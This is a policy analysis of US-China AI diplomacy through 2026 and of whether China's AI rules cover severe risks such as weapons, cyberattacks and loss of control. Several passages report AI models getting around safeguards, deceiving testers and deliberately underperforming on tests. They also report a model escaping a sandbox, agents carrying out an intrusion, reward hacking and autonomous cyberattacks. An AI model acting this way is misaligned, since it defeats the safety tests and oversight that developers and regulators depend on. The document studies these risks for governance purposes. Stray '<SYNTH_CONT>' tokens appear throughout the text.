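Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, both at Tsinghua University, are also cautious. Xiao calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow technical exchanges on evaluation and incidents. Sun would extend an existing US-China statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, then work out more detailed red lines. Both are among the Chinese experts who most favor cooperation, but their proposals fall well short of a comprehensive treaty on frontier AI.

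Official speeches have been more ambitious. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that supports international limits on AI, collects statements going back to 2017. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. He offered to discuss robust rules with all countries under the United Nations. MIRI takes such statements as signs that China wants to coordinate. However, they require little of China, since a speech at Davos does not slow down any Chinese developer.

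### What China signed, joined or proposed

The two versions can be compared with what China has done since 2023.

| Date | Event | Result | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China's own statement of principles | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Shared concern about frontier AI | No |
| May 2024 | US-China talks in Geneva | Exchange of views | No |
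| November 2024 | Biden and Xi's nuclear statement | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China's proposals for cooperation | No |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to set up an AI dialogue | No |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Treaty founding an organization | Yes, for its members once in force |
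| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Date for a dialogue; agreement on an incident channel | No |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Differing accounts of what they agreed | No |

China published the Global AI Governance Initiative less than two weeks before it joined the Bletchley Declaration at a summit organized by Britain. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. China was therefore willing to sign a text negotiated for a Western-hosted summit while promoting its own.

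McGuire mostly remembers the Geneva talks for complaints about chips, but Concordia AI credits the talks with producing the nuclear statement six months later. That statement is the most concrete limit on AI that China and the United States have accepted together. McGuire considers it sensible but a poor model for other agreements, because it does not restrict China's development of AI and because there is probably no other military capability for which both sides would give up the advantages of AI.

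The nuclear statement counts against the view that domestic AI rules prepare the way for international commitments. China's generative AI rules cover services for the public, not nuclear forces, so Xi could make this promise without relying on the CAC, the registry or chatbot tests.

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. Meanwhile, China kept adding regulation, including the labeling rules and the national test standard. If better domestic rules had been enough to get China to negotiate, talks should have been frequent in this period. They resumed when relations between the two leaders improved.

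### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. The announcement did not say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent described its purpose as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal groups, and expected talks within four to eight weeks.

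They took about four months. On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and the two sides also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on the subject. The Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but now economic officials were discussing AI. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and who would attend, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to the "competent department", Beijing Daily reported.

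Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes two decisions on AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two steps, but its fact sheet called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and stated that both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list calls it the "AI Dialogue".

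Trump and Xi took different public positions on AI, with Trump resisting new limits. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. But at the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump may have been describing something Xi said in private, or simply assuming that Xi agreed with him.

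The incident channel was the more practical result, and some commentators compared it to the Cold War hotline. The leaders agreed to it without first going through an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, so McGuire's history may be too pessimistic about such channels. But a hotline does not limit what either side can build, and he expects China to refuse such limits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

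Some people close to the Chinese government wanted firmer terms. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, from a commentary account linked to state media, lists three subjects for the next round: defining a major risk and a serious loss of control, setting rules for reporting incidents, and giving more countries a voice. It argues that reporting should not remain an oral understanding, and that the rules should cover which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It cites unnamed people involved in the Chinese negotiations but does not present the list as an official proposal. Still, Chinese commentators were openly discussing an obligation to report incidents, with consequences for failing to do so, which is some evidence against the idea that Beijing wants talks only to complain about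 chips.

American expectations were similar in content but looser in form. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange would not commit either government to adopt the practices.

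### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese government, Bessent and Trump gave different accounts of what the two leaders agreed about AI.

The Chinese account is the most limited. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The text attributes no remarks about AI to Trump and doesn't mention new rules or military uses.

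On CNBC the next day, Bessent described a much larger agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond nuclear weapons and contradict McGuire's view that they are probably the only military case on which both sides could agree. But Bessent refers both to "any military decisions" and to "major" operations, which differ greatly in scope. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few generals would call that a major operation. The Chinese account does not mention the subject, so the only source for the agreement is one American official.

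Before the meeting, Trump told an APEC audience that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. Afterwards, he told Fox News that he and Xi both supported safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026) takes the first remark from AFP and the second from Reuters. The remarks are compatible if Trump means that each country should write its own rules and discuss them with the other, but they leave little room for a treaty with an international inspector.

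Some reports went further and announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to a Trump interview with NBC. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its article converts dollar amounts into yen, so the English quotation may be a translation back from Japanese. The Reuters accounts of Trump's Fox interview and of Bessent's remarks support a general interest in reasonable rules but do not use the phrase. Even in BigGo's version, Trump says that the leaders did not define "minimum". The article shows at most that Trump spoke in favor of some guardrails, not that the two countries agreed on any.

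The meeting did nothing to settle the dispute over chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. In the CNBC interview, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States was discussing shared safety with China while trying to slow China's progress, much as McGuire had recommended.

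It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. A 24 November article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, discussed what the two countries should talk about next and still described the round as set for that month. There appears to have been no announcement by early December that it had taken place. Officials may have met without publicity, or counted their conversations around the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

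### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The only treaty in the record was signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 by China and 28 other countries. It establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered there. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States is not a member, and the treaty is unrelated to any bargain between Washington and Beijing.

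WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor TNW mentions a duty on members to test models, report incidents or limit what their companies build. Neither says when the agreement will enter into force or how many countries must ratify it first. Treaties of this kind usually require members to pay contributions and take part in governing bodies, so WAICO may bind China in law without restricting any Chinese developer. It could adopt safety standards later, since safety is one of its goals, but its published aims do not mention frontier AI.

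The organization has clearer political uses. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) see it as part of China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance. They report that in consultations before a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and technology. Most other groups ranked safety first. An organization that offers poorer countries technical help therefore gives many governments what they asked for.

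The United States has built its own network through Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by the summer. The groups partly overlap, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

WAICO is good evidence that political interest matters. China accepted a binding agreement that it had proposed, that placed the headquarters in Shanghai and that raised its standing among developing countries. The agreement also shows that Chinese leaders have no general objection to AI commitments in a treaty, but not whether they would accept a treaty that slowed their own companies, which is the kind McGuire has doubts about.

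### What political interest leaves unexplained

Political interest explains the timing of these agreements, including the two-year break and the return to talks, better than the state of Chinese law does. It also explains why the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, can be China's main negotiating partner. A treaty needs two willing governments, so an American president who rejects global regulation could prevent one even if every Chinese model passed a perfect safety test.

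The weakness of the argument is that self-interest can explain almost any decision after the event, whether China signs an agreement or refuses. McGuire avoids this problem by predicting that China will not accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up. Nothing that China agreed to between May and November 2026 clearly contradicts him, because none of it would slow a Chinese developer. The prediction in the Chinese version is that China would accept limits that applied equally to both countries. But the United States is not known to have offered such limits at any of these meetings, so nobody has seen how Chinese leaders would respond.

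A government's interest in making a promise also does little to show whether it can keep it. Xi can keep a promise that a human will decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, because the armed forces answer to him. Keeping a promise that no Chinese company will release a model able to design a pathogen would depend on what regulators know and can enforce. Similarly, Beijing might sincerely agree to report AI incidents to Washington, but if a model escapes from an internal test and its developer has no duty to tell the authorities, Beijing may have nothing to report.

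Domestic rules can also affect how much one country believes the other's statements about AI risks. Sheehan shares much of McGuire's realism. He expects "the cold calculus" of national and political self-interest to guide decisions in both countries, and he opposes trading safety measures for looser chip controls. But he thinks dialogue can still build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, though not in its intentions. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but a detailed conversation often shows whether those officials have thought hard about it and worked on safeguards. Officials who have run tests and written rules can answer questions that go beyond a diplomat's prepared statement.

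That would not satisfy McGuire, who doubts that China would keep its word even if it could. Political interest may decide when Chinese leaders are ready to sign, but the commitments they can credibly offer then depend on what their regulators can already do.

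## Whether severe risks have entered China's rules

Chinese regulators can refuse to approve a chatbot because of what it says about politics. A comparable rule on weapons or loss of control over AI would make it easier for China to keep a promise to other governments on those subjects. Official documents have described these dangers in more detail every year since 2024, and in 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control. But most of the new language is in guidance that developers may legally ignore, and the binding rules have changed much less.

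### Three versions of one framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of severe risks. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 2.0 came out a year later and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0, and Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology center among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies.

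Version 3.0 sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or use it badly. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, and TC260 counts AI escaping human control as one of them.

### Loss of control

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0, TC260 added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

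Version 2.0 also proposed some practical measures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites an appendix under which humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, as well as "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance in a commentary on the CAC's website.

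Version 3.0 describes the danger as partly present already. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI now shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, with models optimizing and recursively improving themselves. It wants people to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The main text lists unexpected behavior among models' inherent flaws. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

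TC260 cites industry reports of models that detected they were being tested and then deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result. The committee acknowledges that such behavior challenges the validity of safety tests. This is a problem for China's approval system, which relies on testing before release. If the new model from Heron, the invented Beijing company, recognized the questions in a security assessment, it could pass and then behave differently with customers.

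### Weapons, cyberattacks and open models

Version 1.0 warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Version 2.0 explained how. Sheehan and Singer consider this explanation perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models are inevitably trained on knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. TC260 also worried that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while composing an answer.

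One proposed remedy was to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. The model would then know less, but it could still retrieve a dangerous paper after release, which is the route TC260 had described. Other official documents were narrower. China's 2025 arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other ways AI could assist with weapons or cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. By September 2026 the country's AI regulator was also flagging risks from AI in biology, according to a later issue of the newsletter.

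Cyberattacks have a category of their own in version 3.0, with three parts:

- **Attack.** People can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and could even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.
- **Defense.** Security systems that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt.
- **Autonomy.** An agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to break into a system, and in serious cases could cause widespread damage without warning.

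The last of these combines cyberattack with loss of control. TC260 refers to repeated cases in research and testing where advanced models autonomously completed multi-step simulated attacks.

This concern stems partly from foreign models. The day before version 3.0 was released, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Chinese rules cannot make an American laboratory test its models, so this fear gives Beijing a reason to want an international agreement.

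Open-weight models entered the framework in 2025 with version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. TC260 wrote that a flaw in an open model could spread to everything people built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. The only countermeasure it proposed was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely, noting that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their safety rules are opaque and outsiders can hardly check them.

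In a state television interview that appears in Chinese Press' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), the interviewer said that version 3.0 also specifies prohibited acts for people who download and use open models. But a prohibition in a voluntary framework carries no penalty of its own, and China has strong reasons not to ban open models. Chinese developers release many of the best ones, and open models can also help defenders. The model platform Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyze a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

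### Risk grading and agents

Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, as SESEC notes, and version 3.0 has an appendix on them. The grade depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Developers and operators should match their safeguards to the grade. An agent that controls a power station would presumably need much stricter safeguards than a horoscope chatbot, although the chatbot might reach more people.

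This would be a change if it became binding, because today's duty to file depends on a service's influence over the public. The "level of intelligence" factor is much closer to the capability thresholds in American and European safety policies. But the other two factors could lower a powerful model's grade. If Heron used such a model only for internal research, it would have few users and no public application, so its grade would depend on how much weight the graders gave to intelligence.

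The longest appendix, at nine pages in Chinese, is a risk management framework for agents. In the main text, TC260 divides the risks from agents into four kinds. For a travel-booking agent, examples of the four would be using an employee's login for something other than booking travel, misreading its goal, obeying a malicious instruction in a hotel website's reply, and storing a false record and acting on it weeks later. These are mostly ordinary security failures, but a much more capable agent could cause severe harm by failing in the same ways.

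TC260 had addressed similar issues earlier in 2026 in a 90-page research report on agents. The report listed 11 threats and dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use. It also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, these measures are a sign of some concern about human control.

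### Which documents create duties

The framework is one of several instruments that could have extended Chinese rules to cover severe risks. The table includes the general ethics review measures, which took effect just before this period and still applied during it.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Content on severe risks | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures (trial) | In force December 2023; draft specific to AI, August 2025 | Binding | Highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake | Ethics review, then a second review by experts |
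| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, future loss of control | None |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | None | Adds open-weight models, risk grading and emergency controls | None |
| Emergency response guide | September 2025 | Voluntary | No explicit treatment of frontier risks | None |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force January 2026 | Law | General support for risk prevention and safety supervision | None new |
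| Agent guidelines | May 2026 | Joint guidelines from regulators | "Operational loss of control" | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior |
| Rules on humanlike AI | In force July 2026 | Departmental rule | Mainly harm to users, especially minors | None specific to severe risks |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | None | Adds self-improvement, deception of testers and autonomous cyberattacks | None |

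The agent guidelines come closest to imposing a duty on loss of control. The CAC and other bodies ask developers to improve their ability to discover improper behavior, intervene, block it and recover from it, and they want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. A developer that could not stop its own agent would clearly fall short. But a request to improve is much harder to enforce than a fixed standard, because an official would find it difficult to show that a developer had improved too little.

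The ethics measures apply to research, whereas the Interim Measures exempt research that the public cannot use. If Heron developed an autonomous system to control hospital equipment, its ethics committee and then outside experts would have to review the project. China therefore has at least one binding check before release. But the ethics measures cover all of science, and the experts judge a proposed project. They do not have to test what the finished model can do, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack.

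The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law adds the least. *AI Safety in China* describes it as mainly a policy signal that does not address the use of AI for cyberattacks. But the CAC could cite the clause's language on risk prevention as the legal basis for a departmental rule requiring tests of AI models' hacking ability.

The rules on humanlike AI impose binding duties, but they cover companion chatbots rather than severe risks. They ban virtual partners for minors, for example. The CAC issued them in the same year that TC260 wrote about self-improving AI. It had evidence of harm to children, and a narrow rule could address that harm quickly. Regulators have not yet applied the same approach to weapons or loss of control.

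### How seriously leaders take loss of control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, identifies the speech as his first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. He had also warned of loss of control in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

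According to the DigiChina commentary, Xi may not share foreign safety researchers' fear that a model could pursue goals its makers did not intend. Similar official language can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's distinction between inherent and derivative risks suggests some concern about flaws in the models themselves. But he used the categories in TC260's framework, where inherent risks also include biased data and faulty chips.

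In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it did not call for slower development.

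Other evidence suggests less alarm. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in 2025 that very advanced AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That ranking came before the incidents of summer 2026, so it may have changed since. It helps explain why officials wrote about the danger for two years without creating a legal duty to address it.

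### The general AI law

A comprehensive AI law could settle whether China's rules cover severe risks by giving frontier developers duties that a departmental rule cannot easily create, but the State Council dropped the draft from its legislative plan in 2025. *AI Safety in China* describes the Cybersecurity Law amendment as part of a strategy in which regulators add AI provisions to existing laws instead of creating a separate one.

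In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, who is in charge of AI at the Foreign Ministry, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on a wider AI law, according to The Straits Times. "Research" is an early stage in Chinese lawmaking, and Sun was speaking to a foreign audience. The statement shows that a law is under discussion again, but not when one might pass or whether it would cover frontier safety.

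Legal scholars have also drafted rules of their own. In 2023 a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a list of risky AI products and services that would need a permit. A 2024 draft by scholars from several universities would have put stricter duties on "critical" AI. *AI Safety in China* covered further expert drafts in October 2026. These drafts show what Chinese lawyers consider workable, and a permit system could easily include tests for dangerous capabilities. But none has legal force, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, observes that academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy.

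### Company pledges and the safety association

Without a law, China has relied on developers' promises. The seventeen companies that signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments in December 2024 agreed, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about them. The pledges list useful practices and show that companies such as DeepSeek accept some responsibility for safety. But the alliance cannot fine a member for breaking them or stop it from releasing a model.

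A pledge to test is also much weaker than a published threshold. In a November 2025 comparison of leading developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described one company's framework that set numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The dishonesty limit is very lenient, but outsiders can see and criticize it. The institute found no published framework for three other companies. A Chinese signatory could meet its 2024 pledge by testing a model privately, without saying what result would have stopped the release.

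The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In Chinese it is called a research network. It is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to hand over a model. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact, which could help with a treaty's technical details. Most published Chinese tests of severe risks have appeared under the names of other organizations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

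### What developers have done

Concordia AI's monitoring project gives the broadest view of how models behave. It assigns each model a Risk Index in four fields: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index reflects safeguards as well as ability, so a very capable model can score low, as the GPT and Claude families consistently did. The project's first report found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* adds that the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families had early spikes in risk, followed by declines in some fields.

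Those results are now out of date. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may account for part of the rise, so the figures do not show that the real danger grew by the same factor. Still, the reports suggest that developers have found it easier to make models refuse dangerous requests than to make them reliably controllable.

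Other tests from 2025 used a warning level, or "yellow line", and an intolerable level, or "red line". No recent frontier model had crossed a red line. Models have become more capable since then, so the result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

#### A two-week delay

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, took the unusual step of holding back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks. On 14 August 2026 it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would first test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests and worked with vetted security partners during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organizations to register before using the models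 most capable of hacking.

A two-week delay gives defenders some time to repair their software and the developer a chance to notice a serious fault. After that, criminals can download the weights and strip out the safeguards. The delay is also short compared with the time many organizations need to install updates. But it sets a precedent, because a leading Chinese developer publicly accepted that a dangerous capability can be a reason to postpone a release. A treaty could build on that principle with longer delays or a rule that some weights should stay closed.

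Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the AI race as a contest of a decade or so over whose technology the developing world uses, who sets the rules of global governance and whose industries benefit most. Her view suggests why China may tolerate slower releases, since a two-week wait does little harm to a country with those goals.

#### Removing cyberattack material

In August, the developer Moonshot's model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot tried to reduce the danger in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. *AI Safety in China* covered the change in late October.

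Users can undo this less easily than a filter, because they would have to teach the model the missing skills. But general skill at programming and reasoning may carry over to attacks, so a model could still be useful to hackers without having seen the material. TC260's advice to keep weapons data out of training may have the same limit, since removing the most dangerous biology papers might only reduce the help a model could give an attacker.

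Moonshot published the weights in early November. Nothing in the framework or the Interim Measures required it to remove the data, and neither limits how good at hacking a model may be.

#### Ambitions in the other direction

Other companies have taken smaller steps. *AI Safety in China* reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working against reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without properly doing its task. But some companies also have plans that could make AI harder to control. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. In September, TC260 had named recursive self-improvement as something to watch. Chinese developers do not have to tell the government before they try it, whereas in California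 there are at least recommendations to let the state limit it.

Even sincere restraint by a few leading companies would cover only part of the industry. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Most are probably far from the frontier, but a small developer can build on a stronger company's open weights without adopting its caution. Thorbecke recommends direct channels for Chinese and American companies and researchers to share safety information. These could spread good methods, but they would also depend on companies' goodwill.

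### Whether standards can turn concern into duties

Concordia AI, like Sheehan and Singer, sees the frameworks as a step toward firmer requirements. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to implement it, and some labeling standards were in force within nine months of that draft. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks.

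TC260's AI safety working group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). More than 350 representatives of over 200 organizations attended. In February, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had added frontier safety to its benchmark, with tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China* called this the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far. The academy belongs to the industry ministry, so officials could build on its tests.

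Skeptics can answer that China has turned some parts of the framework into standards much more readily than others. Labeling became a standard quickly because regulators already wanted it and companies could easily apply it. Concordia AI found that the draft national test standard dropped the long-term risks that the early document had included. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 but accept that political content, the main reason for binding rules so far, will probably remain prominent. A risk's inclusion in the framework is therefore weak evidence that a duty to address it will follow.

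Geopolitechs similarly argues that after the generative AI rules, the CAC did not rush to issue new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly framework. The rules on humanlike AI have since made the claim about binding law less accurate, but it still holds for severe risks, where the CAC has relied on guidance.

Chinese standards can gain force through the approval process, as the recommended test standard already does, so the objection that standards without duties change little is only partly right. If TC260 added a section on pathogens with its own pass mark, Heron would in practice have to meet it at the next filing, even without a new law. That would be a quick and realistic way to bring severe risks into the rules, but it would miss models that Heron kept for internal use, which may be the most capable ones.

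Testing is also a weak point, as some of the people behind the framework admit. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology center, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. China National Radio's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) also quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who describes how the system should combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Wang's remarks suggest that important parts of this system are still missing.

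Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers and did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. Version 3.0 offers foreign governments somewhat more. In it, TC260 calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks and for the early formation of a global governance framework with broad consensus, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform. But the same passage on principles makes promoting innovation the first priority and specifies no limit that China would accept.

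The planned grading standard may give the clearest evidence of how the rules will develop. If TC260 bases the highest grade on what a model can do, and the CAC then refers to that grade in its approvals, Chinese developers will face something close to the capability thresholds in foreign safety policies. If the grade mainly reflects the number of users and the sensitivity of the application, a model that can design a pathogen could receive a lower grade than a popular news app.

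## Whether the existing system could carry out a treaty

New standards could bring severe risks into the approval of chatbots, but a treaty on frontier AI would probably ask for more than a stricter test before launch. Suppose that China, the United States and several other countries agree on five duties:

1. Declare every training run of more than 10^26 computing operations before it starts.
2. Test the model for help with biological weapons, hacking ability and loss of control before anyone outside the development team uses it.
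3. Report serious incidents to the other governments within 24 hours.
4. Protect the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, from theft.
5. Let outside inspectors check compliance.

Heron, the invented Beijing company, is training a model large enough to fall under this agreement. Chinese rules already contain close equivalents of four of the five duties, though these usually cover a narrower range of companies or dangers.

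| Duty | Closest Chinese rule | Whom it covers | What escapes | Smallest legal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare training runs | Algorithm registry | Providers of public services, after launch | Training itself, internal models, runs abroad | State Council regulation requiring notice before a run |
| Test for severe dangers | Security assessment and its test standard | Public-facing services | Internal use, weights published without a service | New tests in the standard; a State Council regulation for models outside the Interim Measures |
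| Report incidents | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Network operators in mainland China | Dangerous behavior that harms no network, private copies of open models | Amended measures that define an AI incident; a regulation for near misses |
| Protect weights | Cybersecurity Law's graded protection scheme | Network operators | Weights that a developer publishes on purpose | Mandatory standard for storing frontier weights |
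| Admit inspectors | None | Nobody | Everything that is not public | Ratified treaty and a law on inspectors' powers |

None of these rules cover military systems. The Central Military Commission makes the armed forces' regulations, and the Cybersecurity Law also leaves the protection of military networks to the commission. If the treaty covered military models, the commission would have to issue separate orders, which outsiders might never see.

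### From signature to domestic duty

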